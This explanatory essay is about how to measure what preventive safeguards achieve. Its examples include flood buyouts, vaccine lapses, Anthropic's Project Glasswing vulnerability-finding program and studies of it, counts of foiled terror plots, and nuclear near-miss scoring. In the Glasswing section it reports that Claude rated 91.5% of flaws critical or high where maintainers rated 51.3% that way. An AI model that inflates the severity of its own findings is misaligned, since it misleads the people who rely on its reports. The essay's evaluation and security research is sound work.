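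Across the whole study area, FEMA had spent $205 million on 1,618 properties and estimated that this avoided more than $330 million in losses from Harvey, or $1.61 for every dollar spent.

This is good evidence because the flood really happened, so there is no dispute about whether the danger was real or how severe it was, and the demolished houses could not have flooded. The main doubt is what the owners would have done without federal money. Some might have moved away or raised their houses at their own expense, and in those cases the project prevented less damage than the study's estimate.

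Such studies are less useful for judging whether a project was a good investment when officials approved it. Suppose a $1 million project saves $2 million in each severe flood, and the chance of one is 2% a year. Over 30 years, the expected saving is $1.2 million, so the project is barely worthwhile. But a study done just after a flood would report $2 saved per dollar spent. There is a 55% chance that no severe flood comes in those 30 years, in which case the project would save nothing and there would be no flood to study. If an agency studies only places that have just had floods, its projects will look better than they are on average.

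FEMA also has a reason to want good results, since it says in the introduction to its *Loss Avoidance Studies* that showing cost-effectiveness is "crucial for continued support." Yet it has published some unimpressive results. Its study of property buyouts in Wisconsin found a return of $1.32 per dollar spent, and its study of 379 buildings in Iowa found $1.02. Its study of nine commercial buildings in Tillamook, Oregon, found only 66 cents, with $3.1 million saved for $4.7 million spent. The Oregon projects may still recover their cost, because every future flood will add to the savings.

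Security researchers can replay some AI-assisted attacks in the same way, provided somebody has captured the attack. In the May 2026 case, independent experts could have run the criminals' program against an unpatched copy of the administration tool, using a valid password. This would have shown whether the criminals' errors kept the program from working, but Google would have had to share the program and name the tool. When a company holds back a model, there is no attack to replay.

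### When protection lapses

Sometimes a community stops using a preventive measure, and the results can be observed. In 2018 two young children in Samoa died after health workers gave them incorrectly prepared measles vaccine. The government suspended the national immunization program for eight months. The deaths and the suspension reduced vaccination coverage that was already poor. *The roles of emergency medical teams*, an account of the outbreak that followed, reports that only 40% of children had received a first dose of measles vaccine. *Measles outbreak in the Pacific* (2019) puts Samoa's coverage at 31%.

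Measles reached Samoa in the second half of 2019, months after vaccination had resumed. By early January 2020, the country of about 195,000 people had recorded 5,697 cases and 83 deaths (Kaspar, Pifeleti and Whitfield, 2020, *The measles emergency is over, but the crisis continues*). Children under five accounted for 87% of the deaths.

Samoa's neighbors provide a comparison group. The same strain of measles reached Tonga, where about 95% of people had been vaccinated. Tonga has roughly half of Samoa's population, and by December 2 it had 440 confirmed or suspected cases and no deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Samoa extends measles emergency*. Fiji, with 94% coverage, had 15 cases and no deaths. If Tonga's patients had died at the same rate as Samoa's, about six deaths would be expected, with a less than 0.2% chance of none. Tonga had no deaths partly because measles there mainly infected teenagers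 and young adults, who are less likely to die of it than small children. But that age pattern probably arose because vaccination had protected the small children.

The comparison is imperfect because the count for Tonga is five weeks older than the one for Samoa, and the countries may differ in medical care or in how early they responded. It also measures the effect of low coverage in general, so it can't show how many of the 83 deaths the eight-month suspension caused.

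Whooping cough provides stronger evidence, because several countries stopped vaccinating and later started again. In Japan, two infants died within 24 hours of vaccination in the winter of 1974–75. The authorities suspended the vaccine for two months and then raised the starting age from three months to two years, according to *Bordetella pertussis population dynamics and phylogeny in Japan*. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* (Decker and Edwards, 2021) reports that cases rose from 206 in 1971 to more than 13,000 in 1979. In England and Wales, acceptance of the vaccine fell to 25% in the mid-1970s and major epidemics returned. Sweden suspended its vaccine in 1979, and the rate of whooping cough more than quadrupled. In all three places, cases fell again after vaccination resumed.

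The Japanese figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because whooping cough peaks every two to five years and they compare a quiet year with an epidemic one. But an ordinary cycle is very unlikely to explain why the disease returned in three places after vaccination fell and declined in all three after vaccination recovered. Changes in housing or medical care can't explain it either, since neither got worse and then better at the right times. Withdrawing a safeguard therefore gives fairly direct evidence of the risk without it, which a quiet period with the safeguard in place can't provide.

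Decker and Edwards also note that concern about the vaccine grew most where vaccination had been so successful that young parents and doctors had never seen severe whooping cough. The parents had less reason to fear the disease, which looks much like the preparedness paradox, but they also had a new reason to worry about the vaccine's side effects.

Researchers can't ethically withdraw a vaccine to measure how many children's lives it saves. Doctors generally accept a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better, and in this case they already have good reason to think the vaccine saves lives. Measles and whooping cough also spread to people who never agreed to take part, including babies too young for the vaccine. But researchers can learn from a lapse in vaccination that somebody else caused. Between 1985 and 1993, they ran nine large trials of new whooping cough vaccines in places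 that weren't routinely vaccinating against the disease, so they didn't have to take protection away from anyone.

AI safeguards lapse too, as OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 did in November 2019, but not every lapse is as easy to interpret as that one. Samoa had no epidemic until the virus arrived, and an AI company that drops a safeguard may likewise see no harm until a capable criminal notices.

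### Fraud, hacking and catastrophe

Withdrawing a safeguard is much easier to justify when the harm is small, frequent and reversible, as with many kinds of fraud. Suppose that a bank turns off its filter against AI-written scams for a random 1% of a million payments. If 30 of the 10,000 unfiltered payments (0.3%) and 297 of the 990,000 filtered ones (0.03%) are fraudulent, the filter prevented about 2,670 frauds. This estimate is a far better measure of the filter's effect than a count of blocked payments. The test let through only about 27 extra frauds, which the bank could refund.

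The test may overstate how much fraud the filter prevents nationally, because a criminal who fails at one bank may try another. To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole regions or countries, for example with difference-in-differences estimation, which compares how much fraud changed in places with and without the filter.

For hacking, replay is often the best of the four methods. Companies can run a captured attack on copies of hospitals' systems and estimate the cost from past break-ins, whereas a randomized trial would unethically leave some hospitals unpatched. Simulation is less reliable because its results depend heavily on what the attackers want. It can still help a company choose between two safeguards. If the company's guess about the number of attacks is three times too high, its estimates for both safeguards will be three times too high, so their ranking will stay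 the same.

None of these methods can show how many lives a safeguard has saved from a catastrophe that has never happened. For example, nobody has started a pandemic with an AI model's help, so researchers have no past event to replay, and removing the safeguards to see what happens would be indefensible. They can only simulate such a pandemic, and they have some of the knowledge they need. Epidemiologists know a good deal about how diseases spread, and researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps beginners with harmless versions of the relevant work.

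But a simulation would also need to include how many people want to start a pandemic, how many of them would turn to AI, how many would succeed with its help, and how many would have succeeded without it. If each of these four figures could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate of lives saved could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The vaccine researchers disagreed by a factor of 13 about a disease that had already killed millions of people and that thousands of scientists had studied. A company can measure how much harder it made one step toward a pandemic, but any estimate it gave of the lives saved would be close to meaningless.

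## A measured AI case: Project Glasswing

Software flaws are much better documented than pandemics that never happened. When a company announces a flaw in one of its products, it normally gets an entry in a public catalog, with a date, a severity score and often the finder's name. Other catalogs list flaws that attackers have used. In November 2026, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used these records to study the effects of Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected organizations.

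### What Anthropic did

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone misuse a program, for example to read a stranger's files. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

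Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before criminals had a similar model. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations. On June 2 it added about 150 more. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Some of the project's repairs may therefore be cases of preemptive prevention, in which a defender using another company's model would otherwise have found the same flaw in time.

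The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. Government tests suggest that it was at least better at exploiting them. On a test in which models try to write working attacks, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

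### Patches, disclosure and zero-days

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and then discloses the flaw by publishing a description. If no patch appears, the finder conventionally waits about 90 days before publishing the details. Most disclosed flaws get a number in an international catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

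When a flaw is disclosed, administrators learn what to repair, but criminals also learn how to break into machines that haven't been patched. A project that discloses thousands of flaws could therefore cause attacks as well as prevent them.

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. Zero-days are most dangerous when attackers find them first, because no patch exists. Mosk counts a flaw as exploited in a zero-day attack if the first public evidence of exploitation dates from the day the flaw was disclosed or earlier.

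### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that firms with a new model disclosed 20 flaws a month before they got it and 50 a month afterward. The model may not deserve credit for all 30 extra flaws, because other AI tools were improving at the same time. To allow for this, a researcher can look at firms that never got the model. Suppose they disclosed 10 flaws a month in the earlier period and 15 in the later one. The calculation has three steps:

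1. Change at firms with the model: 50 − 20 = 30
2. Change at firms without it: 15 − 10 = 5
3. Difference between the changes: 30 − 5 = 25 flaws a month

This is difference-in-differences estimation. It assumes that without the model, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If one group starts with a much higher number than the other, assuming the same percentage growth makes more sense. The firms without the model grew by 50%, so under that assumption the firms with it would have gone from 20 to 30 disclosed flaws a month without it. They reached 50, so the model added 20 disclosures a month, an increase of 67%. Mosk used the percentage version because the average firm with Mythos had been disclosing 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

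The method fails if something else happens to only one of the groups at about the same time. For example, if the Chinese government had ordered firms to keep their flaws secret in April 2026, the calculation would have counted the resulting gap as an effect of Mythos.

### Why Chinese firms

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The 13 were Anthropic, the launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so no Chinese firm could join the project. Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. They could use Chinese AI models, so the study estimates what Mythos added beyond the other AI tools of the time.

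Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can tell foreigners. Mosk looked for signs that the authorities had become stricter after April. Researchers outside China can publish flaws in Chinese products without the maker's cooperation, so a crackdown should have raised the share of flaws published that way. That share fell slightly, from 63% to 61%, and Chinese firms themselves published more flaws than before. This is good evidence against a crackdown, though the data don't include flaws that never reached a public database.

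Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China. This comparison ends in May because some of the firms may have joined the project in June. At least one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, seems to have had the model before then. Anthropic's progress report of May 22, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites Cloudflare's discovery of 2,000 bugs in its own systems as an example of what partners had found. Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May, so it can't have distorted the results much, but its case shows how little of the project's work may appear in public records.

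### More flaws found

Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to two and a half times their expected level. Flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which suggests that the firms were using the model to search their own code. The firms also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a catalog number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. When Mosk repeated the calculation as if the project had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

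The size of the effect is less certain. The increase is about 90% if the comparison includes only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name. Mosk also tried to separate the effect of Mythos from that of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released in February that Chinese firms couldn't use either. This lowers the increase from Mythos to about 63%, but it probably attributes some of the March increase to Opus when partners were already using Mythos. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the increase is about 40%, but that estimate covers only the first two months.

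All these estimates are positive, so the model very probably helped companies find and disclose more flaws. Makers were also as quick as before to fix the flaws that one large reporting program sent them. But disclosures and patches are outputs, so finding out whether the project prevented any harm requires looking at what attackers did.

### Why a smaller share was exploited

Mosk used two catalogs of exploited flaws to date attacks, one from the American government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. The table gives the change in rate at Glasswing firms relative to each comparison group, in percentage points. The Glasswing firms' rate before the launch is in brackets.

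| Outcome | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 (1.4%) | −0.6 (1.6%), could be chance |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 (1.7%), could be chance | −1.2 (1.9%) |
| Share exploited as zero-days | −0.8 (1.2%) | −0.9 (1.4%) |
| Number exploited | Too few cases for a full comparison | No detectable change |

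The share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds compared with the Chinese firms, and the zero-day share fell by about 70%. These shares can fall without any attacks being prevented, so the declines alone don't show that the project prevented most attacks on these companies' products.

Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two of them, or 2%. The firm then uses a new model to find 100 more flaws that no attacker knows about, and discloses those too. Attackers still exploit the same two flaws, so the share falls to 1%, but the firm's customers suffer just as many attacks.

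Something like this seems to have happened. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the exploited share falls by 54%, which is most of the fall Mosk measured. The zero-day share is especially misleading. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, but a model can find a flaw by reading code, without an attack. Adding thousands of such flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

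The number of exploited flaws is therefore the better measure. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk attributes the falling share to dilution and calls the evidence of a decline "suggestive rather than established."

The project may still have prevented attacks, even though the comparison found "no detectable change". The comparison includes only two months of disclosures after the launch, April and May, which would contain about 13 exploited flaws. With so few cases, the 95% margin of error on the three-month count runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%. The project could have prevented more than half of these attacks, and the comparison might have missed it. The comparison also follows each flaw for only three months, so it ends before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National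 Cyber Security Centre reported from September.

Another reason a benefit might not have appeared yet is that attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used that spring and summer before the project began. If Mythos was finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered in 2027, the number of zero-days would not start to fall until then.

So far, the study shows that attackers weren't using the additional flaws, but not that they would have found them. Mosk makes the same distinction, calling the first finding "the premise of pre-emption, but not pre-emption itself." The abstract's conclusion is less carefully worded. It credits AI with helping defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them," which a hurried reader could take to mean that attacks were coming.

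People might also have found some of the flaws without Mythos. Mosk followed outside researchers who look for flaws in companies' products, often for a reward. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, perhaps because the firms were now finding them first. Some of that decline may have begun before the launch. The same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code, so the project may have improved the security of some software that Mythos never examined.

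The results on side effects are fairly reassuring. Published code for exploiting the Glasswing firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but Mosk found no matching increase in attacks. The attack figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, and they depend partly on detection by the Glasswing firms' own security teams. The study's data don't show whether customers installed the patches.

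Finally, Mosk studied the effect of giving Mythos to defenders. Anthropic also claimed that keeping it from the public would prevent harm, and the study doesn't test that.

### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published the same month, was much less favorable. It reports that Anthropic got credit for 442 flaws, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and that attackers had exploited only two of them. It also reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked just 217 as fixed, which Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who counted the credited flaws, called "a staggering failure."

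The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does. Its figures match Anthropic's and come from public records that anyone can check, but there is a problem with what they count.

They cover a different part of the project from Mosk's study. Anthropic used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws it found. The ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products. By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious, most of them still undisclosed.

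The 37,966 findings aren't confirmed flaws either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that its models produced before anyone checked it. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
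| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The dashboard's figure for patches is almost three times VulnCheck's, because Garrity counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed". The gap is even wider for new fixes between September and November. Garrity found 15, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 from its September figure, which Garrity (2026) gave as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity also took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but in Anthropic's ledger "duplicate" means that a finding repeats another of Anthropic's own.

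By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them, leaving about 4,500 reports without a known patch. The share was up from 6% in May (97 of 1,596), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings and write the patches, and says some maintainers asked it to slow down.

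Many of those reports may not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low in severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity's September article contains broader evidence that Claude exaggerates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

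### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Garrity treats the two exploited flaws as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but two out of 442 is a fairly ordinary number. Attackers exploit very few flaws of any kind. In Mosk's data, they exploited about 1% of ordinary companies' flaws within three months of publication. At that rate, the expected number among 442 flaws would be about four, and the chance of two or fewer would be about one in five. Many of the 442 had been public for less than three months, so the expected number would be even lower.

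The count of two is also compatible with opposite accounts of what the project achieved. Attackers might never have discovered any of the other 440 flaws, in which case repairing them prevented no attacks. Or attackers might have discovered and used, say, 40 of them within a year if the patches had not come first.

One of the two flaws was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Attackers used it against more than 700 unpatched sites, months after Ghost's developers had fixed it (Paganini, 2026, *Ghost CMS flaw abused to push ClickFix attacks on hundreds of sites*). The victims included universities, media companies and financial technology companies (The Hacker News, 2026). The patch presumably protected the sites that installed it. But the attackers may have learned of the flaw from its disclosure, in which case finding it also helped cause the attacks. Someone who knew only that the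 flaw was "exploited" could not tell how much harm its discovery had prevented or caused.

### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from criminals' tools, which police and security firms sometimes obtain. They could check whether the tools rely on flaws that Anthropic had already found. Anthropic's ledger would help, because for each finding Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, before it reveals the details. Anyone can later check that the details match the hash, which shows that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. If criminals had built tools around 30 flaws that Anthropic had already listed and maintainers had patched, it would be hard to argue that nobody would have used those flaws.

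Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's reports prevented nothing in those cases, but the earlier patches show that other people were finding some of the same flaws. If honest researchers often find them within a few months, criminals with good tools probably can too.

The unpatched flaws could provide a comparison group. Anthropic knows which confirmed flaws maintainers have patched and when, so it could publish how many patched and unpatched flaws attackers later exploited, without identifying any that remain open. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because maintainers probably patch the most dangerous flaws first. But Anthropic already has more confirmed flaws than it can report at once, so it could choose at random which of several equally severe flaws to report first. The flaws reported later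 would then show how often attackers exploit flaws without an early report, and nobody would have to deliberately delay a repair.

Researchers also need to know who installed each patch. In the Ghost case, they could compare break-ins at patched and unpatched sites, and use server records to count failed attempts at the patched ones. Attempts that failed because of the patch are about as close as researchers can get to observing a prevented attack.

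More data will make it easier to tell whether the project reduced zero-days. The Glasswing firms have about four a month. If the project had halved that number, two months of data would contain about four instead of eight, and a total that low would occur by chance about one time in ten. Over a year the totals would be 24 and 48, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Mosk can extend the study as new data arrive, but the comparison will get harder to interpret once Chinese firms and attackers have models as good as Mythos.

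## What agencies count when they cannot count disasters

Mosk could look for effects of Project Glasswing because public catalogs record which software flaws attackers exploit. Most preventive institutions have no such record of their results, so they tell the public about their activity instead. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why in *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of American government agencies. Wilson asked whether an agency's managers can see the work their staff do (its outputs) and whether they can see how that work changes the world (its outcomes). The answers give four types of agency:

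| | Outcomes visible | Outcomes hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs visible | Production: sending out pension checks | Procedural: inspecting workplaces, running an army in peacetime |
| Outputs hard to see | Craft: fighting a war | Coping: patrolling streets, conducting diplomacy |

Generals in peacetime can count exercises and inspect rifles, but they can't find out whether any of this deterred an enemy. This problem is typical of preventive institutions. Wilson observed that managers in such agencies come to care more about whether staff follow the procedure than about whether it works. The director of an AI testing institute similarly knows how many models the staff tested but not how many attacks the tests prevented. An AI company's threat-intelligence team is procedural to its managers, who can read the case files, but closer to a coping agency to the public, who can't see the results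 or most of the work.

Wilson (1993) applied the idea to the police in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*. Crime rises and falls for many reasons that the police don't control, so they can't take credit for every fall or blame for every rise. Departments therefore measure arrests, response times and the share of cases they close, though these may have nothing to do with how safe the streets are. Police chiefs find these figures attractive because they can order more arrests directly, unlike a fall in crime, and because they have to defend their budgets every year whether or not any results have appeared.

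Counting activity can also distort it. An officer whose promotion depends on arrests has a reason to make ten easy ones instead of one difficult one. Wilson thought better citywide statistics would never solve the problem. He advised the police to choose a single place, such as a park where muggings are common or a bar with frequent brawls, and compare conditions there before and after they intervened.

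Depending on what officials include, a count of foiled plots may not be a count of prevented disasters, even though it looks like one.

### Fifty-four plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed two of the agency's surveillance programs. One collected Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. The other collected the emails and other messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies. On June 18 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that the programs had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" since 2001. Nine days later he gave the exact number as 54. Of these, 42 involved plots and 12 involved people who had given terrorists money or other support. Only 13 of the 54 had any connection to the United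 States.

Alexander's wording was fairly careful, since he said "helped" and "potential", but other people soon dropped these qualifications. Elliott and Meyer of the news organization ProPublica traced how the number spread in *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013). Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programs had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times, "saving real lives," and other members repeated the figure. In October Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that "these weren't all plots and they weren't all thwarted," and Alexander agreed that they weren't all plots.

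The number also combined two programs, and the public argument was mostly about one of them, the phone records, which had played a part in only 12 of the 54 cases. At a Senate hearing in July, within six weeks of Alexander first citing dozens of terrorist events, the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, said that one case came close to passing the but-for test, meaning that the authorities would have failed without the phone records. In that case, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group.

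The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members can read secret files, then examined the 12 cases one at a time. In its January 2014 report on the phone program, the board said it found no threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, for example, investigators found the main plotter through an intercepted email. The phone records later gave them a new number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about. The board also thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without the program. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record went further, saying that any impression officials had given of the program's importance in Moalin's case was inconsistent with that record.

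Two of the board's five members dissented. One, Rachel Brand, argued that a program could be valuable even if it had not yet been the key to stopping an attack. She had a point, because even a very good safeguard against a rare disaster will probably have prevented nothing in most years. But she was defending the program as a precaution, while officials had defended it with a list of successes. Anyone who wants to keep a safeguard for its future value has to estimate that value, and 54 past cases don't help if the safeguard made no difference to them.

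The board was much more favorable to the other program. In a second report in July 2014, it found that surveillance of foreigners had first alerted the authorities to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases it reviewed. The total therefore included real successes, but Congress could not tell from it which program had produced them. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the other program in place.

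### MI5's late-stage plots

Britain's domestic security service, MI5 (2025), published a narrower count, reporting that it and the police had disrupted 19 "late-stage attack plots" since the start of 2020. Laurence Taylor, who leads counterterrorism policing, called them "goal-line saves," according to HSToday's *Terror Police Reveal They Stopped 19 ‘Late-Stage’ UK Attack Plots*. Because it includes only plots that were close to an attack, this count is better evidence that harm would have followed than one that includes money transfers.

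Changes in the number are hard to interpret, though. In September 2021 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said 31 plots had been disrupted in four years, according to Reuters' *UK has foiled 31 terror plots in the last four years* (2021). In October 2024 the total since 2017 was 43, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. If both counts begin in 2017 and use the same definition, the rate fell from about eight plots a year to about four. Perhaps fewer people were planning attacks, or perhaps MI5 was missing more of them. MI5 may also have been catching them earlier, in which case better work lowered the count. The 2025 figure can't be added to this series, because that figure counts from 2020.

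McCallum's latest annual speech, on October 13, 2026, included some claims that outsiders can check. He said that the authorities had arrested more than 50 people over plots linked to Iran, mostly against British Jewish communities, and that prosecutors had charged a man in September with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon (CNN, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026). Two Iranian men also face charges over an alleged plot to bomb a target in Manchester (Eichner, *MI5 reports 50-plus arrests in Iran-linked UK operations*, 2026).

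Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. An arrest shows only that the police suspected someone. In September police arrested several men over a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, an air base that American forces use, and later released them on bail. A trial provides much stronger evidence, because prosecutors have to show what the accused planned and how far they had got, and defense lawyers can challenge the evidence. But even a conviction doesn't establish that the attack would have succeeded, because British law makes it a crime to prepare an attack, and a jury can convict somebody whose bomb would never have gone off. MI5 also announces a total without naming the 19 cases, so outsiders can't match each one to a trial.

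McCallum also said in the speech that MI5 had investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist, and that what it learned had enabled a foreign partner "to prevent a lethal attack on their soil," according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. Without a country, a date or a target, people can't check this claim and can only decide whether they trust him.

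Adler (2026), who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, writes in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that the authorities stop most far-right plots because the plotters talk online, where they are easy to catch early. If so, a rise in foiled plots may partly reflect careless plotters. Adler also notes that MI5 has to protect its budget like any other part of the civil service.

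When the authorities fail to stop a terrorist attack, the public usually finds out. RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK* reports that MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots between July 2021 and November 2022, while Britain suffered three terrorist attacks. The authorities therefore stopped roughly eight of 11, which is more informative than the eight alone. In ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement* (2026), the head of Australia's security service similarly told senators that the service and the police had disrupted 28 major plots since September 2014, but that the service had not known the people who attacked Bondi Beach in December 2025 were planning anything.

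AI companies can't easily produce such a ratio. A successful terrorist attack becomes public knowledge, but the victim of a scam written with a chatbot may never learn that a chatbot was involved. MI5 will now face this problem too. It has caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), and McCallum announced a new center to assess threats from AI.

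### Scoring a near miss

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for nuclear regulators to rely on counting them. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a program that scores accident precursors, which are events or faults that could have been the first steps toward a meltdown. The score is the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor's core.

Suppose that a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency diesel generators is under repair. The other generator starts normally, keeps the cooling pumps running, and nobody is hurt. Analysts score the event by holding fixed everything that went wrong and treating everything that went right as a matter of chance. In a simplified version with invented figures, the core would have suffered damage only if three more things had gone wrong:

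1. The remaining generator failed (4% chance).
2. A portable backup generator failed too (5%).
3. Nobody restored power before the core overheated (10%).

The score is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or two in 10,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand, so this storm would be a precursor but not a significant one. If both generators had been available, both would have had to fail, and the score would have been eight in a million. Having one generator out for repair therefore made the score 25 times as high. This assumes the generators fail independently, though a bad batch of fuel could stop both.

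By the same figures, the chance of core damage without the working generator would have been 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. A plant manager could correctly say that the generator had cut the risk to a twenty-fifth of that, but would almost certainly be wrong to say that it had prevented a meltdown that day.

The NRC also scores faults when no storm comes. Suppose one generator is broken for 30 days before anybody notices, and the plant loses its grid connection about three times a century. The extra risk is

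0.03 × (0.0002 − 0.000008) × 30/365 ≈ 0.0000005

or about five in ten million, which is below the threshold. If nobody had noticed for 90 days, it would have been a precursor.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimeter thick. Nothing had burst, so an agency that counted only meltdowns would not have recorded the danger. The NRC estimated the added chance of core damage from this and other faults at the plant at about six in a thousand.

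Regulators can also add up the scores. Ten events in a year, each scored at two in 10,000, would imply 0.002 expected meltdowns, or one for every 500 such years. A rising total would be a warning long before any meltdown. The main weakness is that the scores come from models of how reactors fail, so if engineers have overlooked a way for a plant to fail, they will score the related events too low.

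Scoring an event well is useless if nobody acts on it. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread the situation but recovered in time. Operators at other plants did not get an adequate warning. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for reporting such near misses and had the space agency, NASA, run it, so that pilots wouldn't be reporting their mistakes to the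 agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. A jump in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The reports are more useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed.

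Agencies can also hold near-miss data for years without using it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. Investigators examined data the FAA had before the crash and found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

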